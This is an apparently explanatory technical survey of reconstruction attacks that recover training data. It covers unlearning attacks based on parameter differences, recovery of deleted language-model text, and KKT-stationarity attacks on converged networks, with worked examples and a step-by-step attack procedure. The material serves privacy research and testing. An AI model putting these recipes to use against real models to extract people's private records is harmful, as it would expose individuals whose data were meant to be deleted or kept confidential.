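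For updates with 100 records, the attacker uses a GAN to generate 20,000 candidates, sorts them into 100 clusters and keeps the most central candidate from each. On MNIST, using the average image of the correct class as the reconstruction gave an error only 5.5% higher than the attack's, so the attack revealed little beyond the records' classes. On CIFAR-10, its error was 60% higher than the attack's.

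Adding noise to the model's predictions lowered the accuracy of class inference on CIFAR-10 by 17%, but the 100-record reconstructions were about as good as without noise. Salem and colleagues suggest that the generator tolerates noise because its input already includes random numbers. Alternatively, the generator may rely mostly on what it learnt from the attacker's own data. Repeating the attack with the prediction change from an unrelated update would help show which explanation is right.

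The attack depends more on having similar data than on knowing the architecture. When the attacker used check-ins from Los Angeles instead of New York, the single-record error rose from 0.68 to 1.1. Using a smaller network as the stand-in changed the results by less than 2%. Each update contained only new records, whereas many operators would mix new data with old.

### The deletion formula

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask companies to delete their data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reflects the deleted records. The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without them. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that even full retraining can expose a deleted record to someone who has the model's parameters from before and after retraining.

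At a stationary point, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. After one example is removed, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, and retraining moves the parameters until they do again. How the parameters move depends on the removed example's gradient and on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change.

For linear regression the relationship is exact. Let each row of X be a training record, including a 1 for the intercept, and let Y be the list of outcomes. The parameters θ of the full fit satisfy

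XᵀXθ = XᵀY

Deleting a record x with outcome y removes xxᵀ from XᵀX and xy from XᵀY, so the new parameters θ₋ satisfy

(XᵀX − xxᵀ)θ₋ = XᵀY − xy

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

XᵀX(θ − θ₋) = x·(y − xᵀθ₋)

The right-hand side is the deleted record multiplied by one number, the new model's error on that record.

Take the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The full fit has intercept −1/3 and slope 2. Without the third point, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so θ − θ₋ = (−1/3, 1). The rows of XᵀX are (3, 3) and (3, 5), and multiplying by the difference gives

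(3·(−1/3) + 3·1, 3·(−1/3) + 5·1) = (2, 4)

The deleted record has the form (1, x), so the product's first entry, 2, is the error. Dividing the second entry by the first gives x = 2, just as dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the neuron's input. The new model predicts 2 at this point, and adding the error of 2 gives y = 4. The product matches the deleted point, (2, 4), only by coincidence. If the point had been (2, 5), the product would have been (3, 6).

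If the third point had been (2, 2), both fits would have been (0, 1) and the attacker would have learnt nothing. Bertran and colleagues note that the attack cannot recover a record that the new model already predicts exactly.

### Estimating the missing matrix

The attacker has θ and θ₋ but not XᵀX, which depends on the private data. Bertran and colleagues estimate XᵀX from public records drawn from the same population. If the public records in the example have inputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, the estimated matrix has rows (4, 4) and (4, 6). Multiplying it by the difference between θ and θ₋ gives (2.67, 4.67), and dividing the second entry by the first gives x = 1.75 instead of 2. A larger and more representative public sample would usually reduce this error.

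The size of the public sample affects the recovered y but not the recovered x, because the division cancels it out of x. Doubling the correct matrix in the example gives (4, 8), which still yields x = 2 but incorrectly gives an error of 4 and an outcome of 6. To recover y, the attacker also needs to know roughly how many records the model trained on.

Anyone who implements the attack from the paper should also check the scale, because the published derivation divides the error by an extra term that belongs with the matrix of the remaining records. The term cancels when the attacker solves for x, but using it to solve for y would give y = 5.7 in the example.

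Many regression models also penalise large parameters, which adds a constant to the diagonal of XᵀX. The attacker usually doesn't know this constant, and Bertran and colleagues ignore it.

### Other losses

For other losses, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of XᵀX. With the deleted record gone, the remaining gradients at the old parameters θ sum to −∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the deleted record's gradient. Retraining has to bring this sum back to zero. If the Hessian of the remaining records stays roughly constant along the way,

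H(θ − θ₋) ≈ −∇ℓ

For linear regression, this is exact. In the example, the remaining two points give a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the product is (1/3, 2/3). The ratio of its entries is again 2, but the first entry is now the old model's error on the deleted point. With thousands of records, one record makes little difference to the matrix.

The attacker estimates the Hessian H from public data. For logistic regression, each public record has weight p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability, so records with p closest to 0.5 get the most weight. The Hessian of a large network has too many entries to store, but standard software can multiply it by a vector without forming the full matrix. The approximation gets worse as the loss becomes less quadratic.

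The attack also works when a fixed transformation comes before the linear layer, for example when an organisation retrains only the last layer of a public network. The attacker recovers the transformed record and then searches for an input that the transformation maps to it.

### Recovering records from simple models

Bertran and colleagues used half of each dataset for training and half as the attacker's public data. They deleted each training record in turn, retrained the model fully with the same settings, and measured the cosine similarity between the deleted record and the reconstruction. The two baseline guesses were the average public record and the public record whose prediction changed most after the deletion.

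For linear regression on census income data from New York, California and Texas, the reconstructions were nearly perfect. The models were weak and explained only about 30% of the variation in income. A strong membership inference attack on a single version of a model did hardly better than chance, but an attacker with both versions could reconstruct whole records.

Reconstructions from logistic regression and support vector machines were less exact because of the Hessian approximation, but the attack still beat both baselines on the original census columns. When the support vector machines used randomly transformed columns, guessing the public record with the largest prediction change worked about as well as the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered recognisable photographs from a linear classifier on 4,096 random features, even though the classifier labelled only half of images correctly.

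In all these tests, the deletion was the only change. If an operator also added new customers in the same update, the difference between the two models would be harder to interpret.

### Retraining noise in deep networks

The simple models have essentially one best fit, so retraining them gives predictable parameters. Retraining a deep network can give different parameters even on identical data, because the batch order and other random choices vary. The change in parameters that the attacker sees then combines the effect of the deletion with the effect of this randomness.

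In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the deleted image's gradient as the raw difference between the model's parameters before and after deletion, without correcting for curvature, and then ran Geiping and colleagues' search on that estimate. The networks were trained on public images and then for one pass over private ones. The attack recovered recognisable images when the developer used approximate unlearning, which here removed a record with a single gradient step. After full retraining, it generally failed unless the private training set was tiny; with eight images, some objects were recognisable. Training for up to three passes instead of one made recovery harder, especially after retraining.

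The class of the deleted data is easier to infer than its content. A user who can only query the model creates ten inputs per class that the old version classifies with near certainty, then runs them through the new version. The class whose confidence falls most is probably the one that lost data. Hu and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned on 512 photographs in ten classes, deleting images from each class in turn. Random guessing would be right one time in ten.

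| Share of the class deleted | Classes identified, approximate unlearning | Classes identified, full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 5 images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Hu and colleagues also tried three defences for approximate unlearning and concluded that all of them reduced accuracy too much. Their figures don't support this for fine-tuning. Briefly fine-tuning the new model on 100 extra images raised its accuracy by 17%. It also raised the LPIPS score of the reconstructions to 0.50, the level at which they consider an image blurred. Adding noise gave similar protection, with a score of 0.49, but reduced accuracy by 7%.

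Most approximate methods also take training steps on the retained data to preserve accuracy, so the parameter difference combines gradients from the deleted and retained data. *DRAUN* (2025) explains why ordinary gradient inversion fails on such updates. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) address this with a small sample of similar data. They compute gradients for this sample under both models, remove from the parameter difference the directions that are still prominent after unlearning, and keep those that were prominent before it. For example, suppose the retained data's gradients all point along the first axis and the deleted record's gradient is (2, 1). Removing the first axis leaves (0, 1), so the attacker recovers only the part of the deleted record's gradient that the other records don't share.

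Maheri and colleagues found that membership inference after unlearning worked best on records with large gradients in the original model. Their defence reduces these gradients and also moves the parameters in ways that barely affect predictions. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the output. The attacker then has to separate these parameter changes from the effect of the deletion.

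### Deleting several records at once

Operators often collect deletion requests and process them together to save computation. The deletion formula then gives a sum:

XᵀX(θ − θ₋) = x₁·(error on record 1) + x₂·(error on record 2) + …

Suppose the earlier dataset also contained (3, 4), and the operator deletes it together with (2, 4). The new fit is again (0, 1), with errors of 2 on (2, 4) and 1 on (3, 4). The product is 2·(1, 2) + 1·(1, 3) = (3, 7), and dividing 7 by 3 gives x = 2.33, a value that neither person had. A batch produces similar mixtures in a neuron's gradient, but a linear regression has only one output, so the attacker has no second mixture to compare.

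Deleting records in groups weakens an attack but does not stop it. For logistic regression, *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) measured membership inference by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record never in the training set. The AUC fell from 0.972 for single deletions to 0.842 when the operator deleted 0.2% of the records together. When Hu and colleagues deleted 128 images at once, a few reconstructions were still recognisable, but the five they show are selected examples.

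### Deleted text

An attacker can also compare two versions of a language model by the probabilities they give for the next word. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), the attacker uses these probabilities to generate text, favouring words that have a higher probability under the old model than under the new one. For example, suppose the probability of "asthma" falls from 0.30 in the old model to 0.05 in the new one, while that of "healthy" rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The attacker prefers "asthma", even though "healthy" is more likely under both models. This works even when the operator has retrained the model without the deleted text. *TRACE* instead uses changes in the word embeddings to shortlist candidate words, then assembles sentences from them.

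*ReTrace*, a newer attack that uses reinforcement learning to guide the search, also outperformed the parameter-difference attacks of Hu et al. and Bertran et al. In its best result, it recovered 73.1% of deleted records.

### Why testing each version separately is not enough

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an extreme example of two releases that are harmless separately but not together. A system first publishes a random string of bits, such as 1011. When asked to delete the record 0110, it flips each published bit where the record has a 1 and publishes the result, 1101. Each string is random on its own, so a test of either one would find no leak. Comparing them shows that the second and third bits changed, so the deleted record was 0110.

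In a variant of this example, the system combines the random string with a randomly chosen record from those that remain. One person's deletion request then exposes someone else who made no request. A tester therefore has to check what comparing consecutive releases reveals about the remaining records as well as the deleted one. Bertran and colleagues point to stronger definitions of deletion that can rule out their attack, for example by requiring the whole sequence of released models to satisfy a condition like differential privacy.

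## Recovering training examples from the stationarity conditions of a converged network

The deletion formula needs two versions of a model, but for some classifiers one is enough. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable training images from the final weights of small image classifiers, without seeing a gradient or an earlier version. The attack relies on a theorem that, after long enough training, gradient descent brings the weights close to a weighted sum of terms from the hardest training examples. The attacker looks for inputs that produce the same sum.

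### Why training examples end up in the weights

The theorem is simplest for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network turns an input x into a single number Φ(θ; x), whose sign gives the predicted class. The signed output q = yΦ(θ; x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss for one example is log(1 + e^−q).

This loss falls as q grows but never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its parameters raises every signed output and lowers the loss further, so training never reaches a finite stationary point. The parameters keep growing, and only their direction, meaning the ratios between them, can converge.

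A few examples determine that direction. An example with signed output q has a weight of roughly e^−q in the gradient, so one with an output of 5 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with an output of 15. As all the outputs grow, the examples with the lowest outputs supply nearly all of the gradient. The parameters are the initial weights plus all the gradient steps, and the steps eventually outweigh the initial weights.

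*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss has no term for this distance, so researchers call the tendency an implicit bias. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this bias is desirable because many directions fit the training data, and standard theory predicts that those with a large margin do well on new data.

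The weights converge slowly to their final direction. For almost every dataset, their distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance, so a tiny training loss is weak evidence that the weights have reached their final direction.

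### The theorem for neural networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result beyond linear models, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, completed it. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- **The network is homogeneous.** Multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network, for instance, multiplies the output by 8. The first layer may have biases, because they act like weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Biases in later layers break the rule, and so do skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it.
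- **The loss has an exponential tail.** The logistic loss qualifies, as does the exponential loss e^−q.
- **Training follows gradient flow**, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li also cover steps of ordinary size, but only for networks smoother than those with ReLU.
- **The network fits the data without error.** At some point the total logistic loss must fall below log 2, or about 0.69. An example with a signed output of 0 has exactly this loss, so a lower total means that every example is on the correct side.

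Haim and colleagues give the last threshold as 1, which is correct for the exponential loss. With the logistic loss, a total of 0.8 could come from a single misclassified example.

Under these assumptions, the parameters grow without limit and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Finding the shortest θ that gives every example a signed output of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest minimum signed output. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the parameters repeatedly approach is that of a KKT point. Under a mild technical condition that common layer types satisfy, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the parameters converge to a single direction instead of circling endlessly.

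For a linear classifier, a KKT point always has the largest possible margin. A deep network may reach a KKT point with a smaller margin, but this doesn't matter to the attacker because the conditions still hold. Later theory covers some networks and optimisers outside these assumptions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes networks with skip connections, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin using other measures of parameter size.

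### The four KKT conditions

To derive the conditions, give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ and combine the constraints with the objective:

½‖θ‖² − Σ λᵢ(yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the first condition. The other three restrict the values of the outputs and multipliers.

1. Stationarity: θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)
2. Primal feasibility: yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i
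3. Dual feasibility: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
4. Complementary slackness: λᵢ = 0 for every i with yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) > 1

In the stationarity condition, ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, computed at the input xᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on that example is the same vector multiplied by a number. The attack therefore resembles gradient matching, since both search for inputs whose gradients add up to a known vector. Here the known vector is the published parameters, and the attacker also has to find the multiplier of each example.

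### A linear example with a second solution

For a linear classifier, Φ(w; x) = w·x and the derivatives with respect to w are just x. The stationarity condition becomes

w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Suppose the training data are x₁ = (2, 0) with label +1 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label −1. The first constraint requires the first entry of w to be at least 0.5, and the second requires the second entry to be at most −1. The shortest such vector is w = (0.5, −1). The multipliers are 0.25 and 1, because

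0.25·(2, 0) − 1·(0, 1) = (0.5, −1)

Both signed outputs equal 1 and both multipliers are positive, so all four conditions hold.

An attacker who sees only w could also propose a dataset containing only the point (0.4, −0.8), with label +1 and multiplier 1.25. The product 1.25·(0.4, −0.8) is again (0.5, −1), and the point's signed output is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. This dataset satisfies all four conditions, although the point was never in the training data.

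The false point is a blend of the real ones. In a linear classifier, (0, 1) with label −1 has the same effect as (0, −1) with label +1. Mixing 20% of (2, 0) with 80% of (0, −1), in proportion to their multipliers of 0.25 and 1, gives (0.4, −0.8). Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that ReLU networks allow similar blends of examples that share a label and activate the same neurons.

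Knowing that the data contained one example of each class is not enough to recover them. The points (1, −0.5) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1, with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.75, also satisfy every condition. Only the second point is from the training data, but w gives no way to tell which one is. The two entries of w supply two equations, while the two examples have six unknowns, consisting of four input values and two multipliers.

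### How a nonlinear network supplies more equations

The stationarity condition gives one equation for each parameter, and in a ReLU network different neurons can give different information. For neuron j in the first layer, the equation is

wⱼ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

where sᵢⱼ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the neuron's input sum. It is zero for any example that leaves the neuron inactive. Each neuron's weights are therefore a weighted sum of only those examples that activate it.

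Take a network with two hidden neurons and no biases:

Φ(x) = 0.71·ReLU(w_A·x) − ReLU(w_B·x), with w_A = (0.71, 0) and w_B = (0, 1)

It satisfies the KKT conditions, up to rounding, for the same two training examples, with multipliers of 0.5 and 1. A neuron with an input sum of exactly 0 counts as inactive. Only x₁ activates neuron A, so A's weights are a multiple of (2, 0). Only x₂ activates neuron B, so B's weights are a multiple of (0, 1). The false point (0.4, −0.8) no longer fits because it leaves neuron B inactive and so cannot account for B's weights.

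This network's six parameters give six equations for the six unknowns, but the solution is not unique, since doubling x₁ and halving its multiplier still satisfies all six. First-layer biases would remove this ambiguity, because a neuron's bias satisfies the same equation as its weights but without the factor xᵢ. If only one example with a nonzero multiplier activates the neuron, dividing the weights by the bias gives that example exactly, as in the division attack on gradients. If several such examples activate it, the division gives a mixture of them.

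A network with p parameters gives p equations. A training set of n examples with d values each has n(d + 1) unknowns, including the multipliers. A linear classifier always has too few equations, but large networks often have more than enough. The main network in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Haim and colleagues has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and about 4.07 million parameters, while 500 CIFAR-10 images and their multipliers make about 1.54 million unknowns.

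Experiments in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) support this way of counting. A model could memorise its training labels once it had as many parameters as examples, but the reconstruction error fell only when p was of the order of nd. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) uses a similar count to explain why training data is easier to reconstruct from larger networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered from one simple type of network if it is wide enough.

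The count is only a rough guide, because many equations can repeat the same information. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined two-layer networks with different activation functions in *Data Reconstruction*. Without an activation function, the stationarity conditions determine only the sum Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, however wide the network is, so an attacker learns no more than in the linear example. If the activation function squares its input, the conditions determine only a matrix of products between input values, summed over the examples. If it cubes its input or raises it to a higher power, they can determine the individual examples, provided the network has enough neurons and the inputs meet some further requirements.

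### The attack step by step

Haim and colleagues' attack needs the architecture, the final parameters and a rough upper limit on the number of training examples.

1. The attacker chooses a number of candidates, m, that is at least twice the expected number of training examples.
2. The attacker gives half of the candidates the label +1 and the other half −1, and keeps these labels fixed. Each class then has enough candidates even if all the real examples belong to it.
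3. The attacker fills the candidates with random values and gives each one a random multiplier between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker adjusts the inputs and multipliers to minimise the violation of the KKT conditions, while the network's parameters θ stay fixed.
5. The attacker discards candidates with multipliers close to zero, and all but one of any group of near-duplicates.
6. In a test, the researcher then compares the remaining candidates with the training data.

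The quantity to minimise in step 4 is

α₁‖θ − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + α₂ Σ max(−λᵢ, 0) + α₃R

The first term measures the violation of stationarity and the second penalises negative multipliers. For images, the prior term R only penalises pixel values outside the permitted range, so it contains much less information than the generators that some gradient-matching attacks use. Haim and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 5 and 1.

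Step 5 is necessary because the fit can be perfect even with surplus candidates. A candidate with a multiplier of zero can take any value without changing the sum. Two identical candidates can also split the multiplier of one real example.

The attack leaves out primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both compare signed outputs with 1. Real training brings the weights close to the direction of a KKT point but stops at a different length, so the attacker doesn't know the lowest signed output. If the linear classifier above stops at w = (5, −10), both training examples have a signed output of 10, and stationarity still holds with multipliers of 2.5 and 10. However, the point (2, −4) alone, with multiplier 2.5, also gives (5, −10). Its signed output is 50, but an attacker who doesn't know that the correct output is 10 can't reject it for that reason.

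ReLU causes the same difficulty here as in gradient matching, so Haim and colleagues replaced its derivative with a smooth sigmoid during the search. The attacked network kept ReLU.

### What the attack recovered

The first test used 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels, and a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. Starting from 100 random candidates and using no prior, the attack recovered all 20 points with slight errors. The usual form of model inversion, which searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs, found only seven.

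For the image tests, Haim and colleagues trained networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and odd from even digits in MNIST. They trained the main networks, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, on 500 images for a million steps of full-batch gradient descent. The networks classified every training image correctly, and their test accuracy was 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on MNIST. The best reconstructions closely resembled individual training images, with some noise. Model inversion on the same networks produced blurred images typical of a class.

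Haim and colleagues show the 45 best reconstructions for each dataset but do not count how many succeeded. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) give a count for a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, also trained on 500 images in two classes. They call a reconstruction good if its SSIM is above 0.4, a threshold they chose because reconstructions above it looked similar to their training images. By this measure, the attack recovered 40 images, or 8% of the training set.

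The matching procedure makes the attack look more useful than it would be to a real attacker. Haim and colleagues ran it 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates for 500 images. For each training image, they averaged the most similar candidates and scored the result. A real attacker could not do this without already having the training images. The tests therefore show that the weights contain enough information to reconstruct some images, but not that an attacker could pick the reconstructions out of the 100,000 candidates. A tester can estimate how much the selection contributes to the scores by matching the same candidates to images outside the training set and counting how many of those images pass the threshold.

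Computing power is a smaller obstacle. One run with 1,000 candidates took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 100 runs would take about two days. The attacker also needs to know how the developer prepared the data. In these tests, the developer had subtracted the average training image from every input, so the attack recovers images with that average subtracted.

Haim and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, the architecture and the training method. They attacked networks trained on 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and recovery became harder as the training set grew. With 1,000 images there are about 3.07 million unknowns, still fewer than the network's 4.07 million equations. But the attacker uses 2,000 candidates and so must search over more than 6.1 million values. Other tests used narrower hidden layers of 100 neurons and networks with up to four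 hidden layers.

| Change to the network or its training | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Biases in every hidden layer | High-quality reconstructions, although the theorem does not apply |
| Batches of 50 images instead of the whole training set | Still recovered training images |
| 10,000 steps instead of a million | About the same quality |
| Standard initial weights in every layer, 10 or 50 training images | Lower quality, with some resemblance to training images |
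| Convolutional layers | No successful reconstruction |

The third row is surprising because training was much further from complete. The MNIST network in that test still misclassified some of its training images, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The attack can therefore work on networks that don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, so a publisher can't rule it out by showing that a network violates one of them.

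The initial weights seem to matter more. In their main tests, Haim and colleagues gave the first layer random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001, much smaller than usual. Initial weights are not a sum of the network's derivatives at the training examples, so they act as an error in the attacker's equation until the gradient steps outweigh them. This can take extremely long because, according to Lyu and Li's growth rate, the parameters of a three-layer network grow roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of the training time. Squaring the training time increases their norm by only about 26%. Small initial weights reduce this error from the start. Buzaglo and colleagues later removed the need for small initial weights by attacking networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

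### Why the attack recovers only margin examples

By complementary slackness, an example with a signed output above the minimum has a multiplier of zero, so it drops out of the stationarity condition that the attacker uses. Only margin examples, whose constraints hold with equality, remain.

In the linear example, suppose the training data also contained x₃ = (4, −1) with label +1. Its signed output under w = (0.5, −1) is 2 + 1 = 3, above the required 1. Adding x₃ therefore does not change the maximum-margin solution, so an attacker who sees w cannot tell whether x₃ was in the data, let alone find its values.

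The image experiments match the theory. Haim and colleagues compared each CIFAR-10 image's best SSIM with the network's output for that image, and found that the good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin, which are the training images hardest for the network to classify. As with peeling, people with unusual records may therefore be the most exposed.

A developer who has the training data can find the exposed examples without running the attack, by computing every example's signed output and listing the examples whose values are close to the smallest. The developer can also check how closely the stationarity condition holds. With the true inputs, the condition's right-hand side is linear in the multipliers, so nonnegative least squares finds the best-fitting multipliers. If the fit leaves much of θ unexplained, the true data do not solve the attacker's equation well, and this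 form of the attack is likely to work poorly.

An example far from the margin may still be vulnerable to other attacks. It contributed to the gradient early in training, before its signed output grew, and real training stops long before that contribution vanishes. Haim and colleagues leave open whether a better method could recover such examples too.

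## Where stationarity-based recovery works, and when its answer is not unique

Later researchers extended Haim and colleagues' attack beyond two-class networks with small initial weights by changing the equation the attacker tries to solve. They disagree about whether solving it recovers the actual training data, because very different datasets can fit the same weights.

### Several classes

A network with several classes computes one score per class and picks the highest. An example's margin is then the gap between the score of its true class and the highest other score. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the gap is 1, and only the second class affects it. Buzaglo and colleagues put this gap in place of the signed output, which gives the stationarity condition

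θ = Σ λᵢ ∇(score of the true class − highest other score)

with the derivatives computed at each xᵢ. In the full theory, every pair of an example and a wrong class has its own multiplier, which makes 4,500 multipliers for 500 images in ten classes. A search over all of them failed, while a search with one multiplier per image worked.

The attack recovered 101 images with an SSIM above 0.4 from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes, compared with 40 from a network trained on the same number of images in two classes. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that more classes produce more margin examples. The attack recovered about a fifth of the ten-class network's training set even though the network classified only 32% of test images correctly.

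### Weight decay and other losses

Weight decay adds a penalty of (ω/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, where ω sets its strength. The weights can then stop growing and settle at a finite stationary point, where the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel:

θ = −(1/ω) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the network's output. The attacker doesn't know these derivatives, so they take the place of the multipliers. They may have either sign. The equation holds for any differentiable loss, including regression losses.

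In the earlier one-parameter model, which predicts θx from the record x = 2, y = 6, a weight decay of 0.8 moves the final θ from 3 to 2.5. The prediction is then 5, the derivative of the loss is −1, and the stationarity condition becomes 2.5 = (1/0.8)·1·2. Without weight decay, the model fits the record exactly, so ℓ′ is zero and the record's term in the condition is zero too.

Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from networks trained with squared error and two other regression losses. The images with the highest remaining loss were the easiest to recover. Weight decay removed the need for small initial weights and made the attack work on a small convolutional network, where Haim and colleagues had failed. At some strengths, weight decay exposed more images than small initial weights did. An earlier workshop paper by the group, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*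 (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023), confirmed that the attack can work even if the network misclassifies some training images.

A tester can check how well this equation holds without running the attack. The difference between its two sides equals the gradient of the full training loss, including the penalty, divided by ω. A gradient of length 0.001 therefore means a difference of length 1 if ω is 0.001, but 0.01 if ω is 0.1.

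### Classifiers built on pretrained features

Organisations with few images often pass them through a large public model and train a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. The attacker first solves the stationarity condition for the embeddings, then searches for an image whose embedding under the public model points in the same direction as the recovered one. The search compares directions because the recovered embeddings often have the wrong length.

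Using embeddings makes the first stage much smaller because each embedding has 768 values, whatever the size of the photograph. A classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons has about 385,000 parameters, far more than the 76,900 unknowns in 100 embeddings and their multipliers. A single linear layer for two classes would have only about 768 parameters, and Oz and colleagues report that the attack struggles with linear models.

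Oz and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 photographs of food or of plants and animals, using weight decay. All but one of the two-class models exceeded 95% test accuracy, making them far more useful than the classifiers in earlier attacks. Many of the best reconstructions clearly resembled particular training photographs. Reconstruction quality depended heavily on the public model, because some embeddings are hard to turn back into images even when the attacker has them exactly. For CLIP, one of the four public models, they used an image generator, and the results often matched the training photographs only in the kind of object shown. They also rescaled each recovered CLIP embedding to the length of the true one, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

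In the original tests, the researchers needed the training images to pick out the good candidates. Oz and colleagues also developed a way to select candidates without those images. Repeated runs of the first stage produced 25,000 candidate embeddings. Turning one into an image takes about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, so converting them all would take about 17 months. Candidates that resemble training examples tend to cluster, because different runs find them repeatedly. Oz and colleagues therefore sorted the candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates within each of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages, which takes less than a day. Many of the resulting images resembled training photographs.

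### Very wide networks

Some networks are so wide that each weight hardly moves during training. The derivatives of the output then stay almost constant, and the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of the derivatives at the start:

θ_final − θ_start ≈ Σ αᵢ ∇Φ(θ_start; xᵢ)

This is called the neural tangent kernel regime. With squared loss, a typical training example has a nonzero coefficient αᵢ, so the equation contains information about nearly all the examples, not only those on the margin. Tansley and colleagues cite a proof by Loo and colleagues that an attacker can recover the entire dataset in the infinite-width limit.

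The attacker needs the initial weights as well as the final ones. The initial weights are available when a developer fine-tunes a public model or publishes the random seed, but are otherwise usually private. Shen and colleagues found the attack most stable on small datasets and tested it on 100 images. They also describe a 2025 method by Tian and colleagues that simulates training and is meant for networks whose weights move too much for this approximation to hold. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) attacks kernel methods, which are closely related to very wide networks, using only the model's outputs for queries.

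A random-features model is a simpler case, in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the last layer is trained. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* reconstructs all 100 training images, of frogs and trucks, from such a model with about 3 million parameters. Some reconstructions in these experiments were negatives, with the sign of every pixel value reversed, because ReLU features leave the sign of an image ambiguous.

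### Networks with built-in symmetry

A group-invariant network gives the same output for an input and its transformed versions, such as a photograph and its mirror image. The derivatives are also the same, so all versions satisfy the attacker's equation equally well. A mirrored photograph would still be a serious leak, so Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) count any transformed version as a correct reconstruction in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*.

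The attack nevertheless did badly, because the search drifted towards the average of all the versions. For a row of two pixels, (3, 1), the mirror image is (1, 3) and the average is (2, 2), so the difference between the pixels is lost. Once a candidate is symmetric, gradient descent keeps it symmetric.

Elbaz and colleagues scored reconstructions by structural dissimilarity, where lower is better. For networks trained on 50 handwritten digits, the standard attack scored 0.464 when mirroring an image left the network's output unchanged, and 0.471 when eight rotations and reflections did. Generating the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking images, improved these scores to 0.285 and 0.314. The symmetry therefore weakens the standard attack, but a prior like this one can offset much of the effect.

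### How much the attack recovers

| Model | Training images | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, more than 50 neurons per hidden layer | 10 | All |
| Two classes, up to 1,000 neurons per hidden layer | 500 | At most 8% |
| Ten classes, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer | 500 | 101 |
| 100 classes, 10,000 neurons per hidden layer | 5,000 | A few dozen |
| Random features, 3 million parameters | 100 | All |

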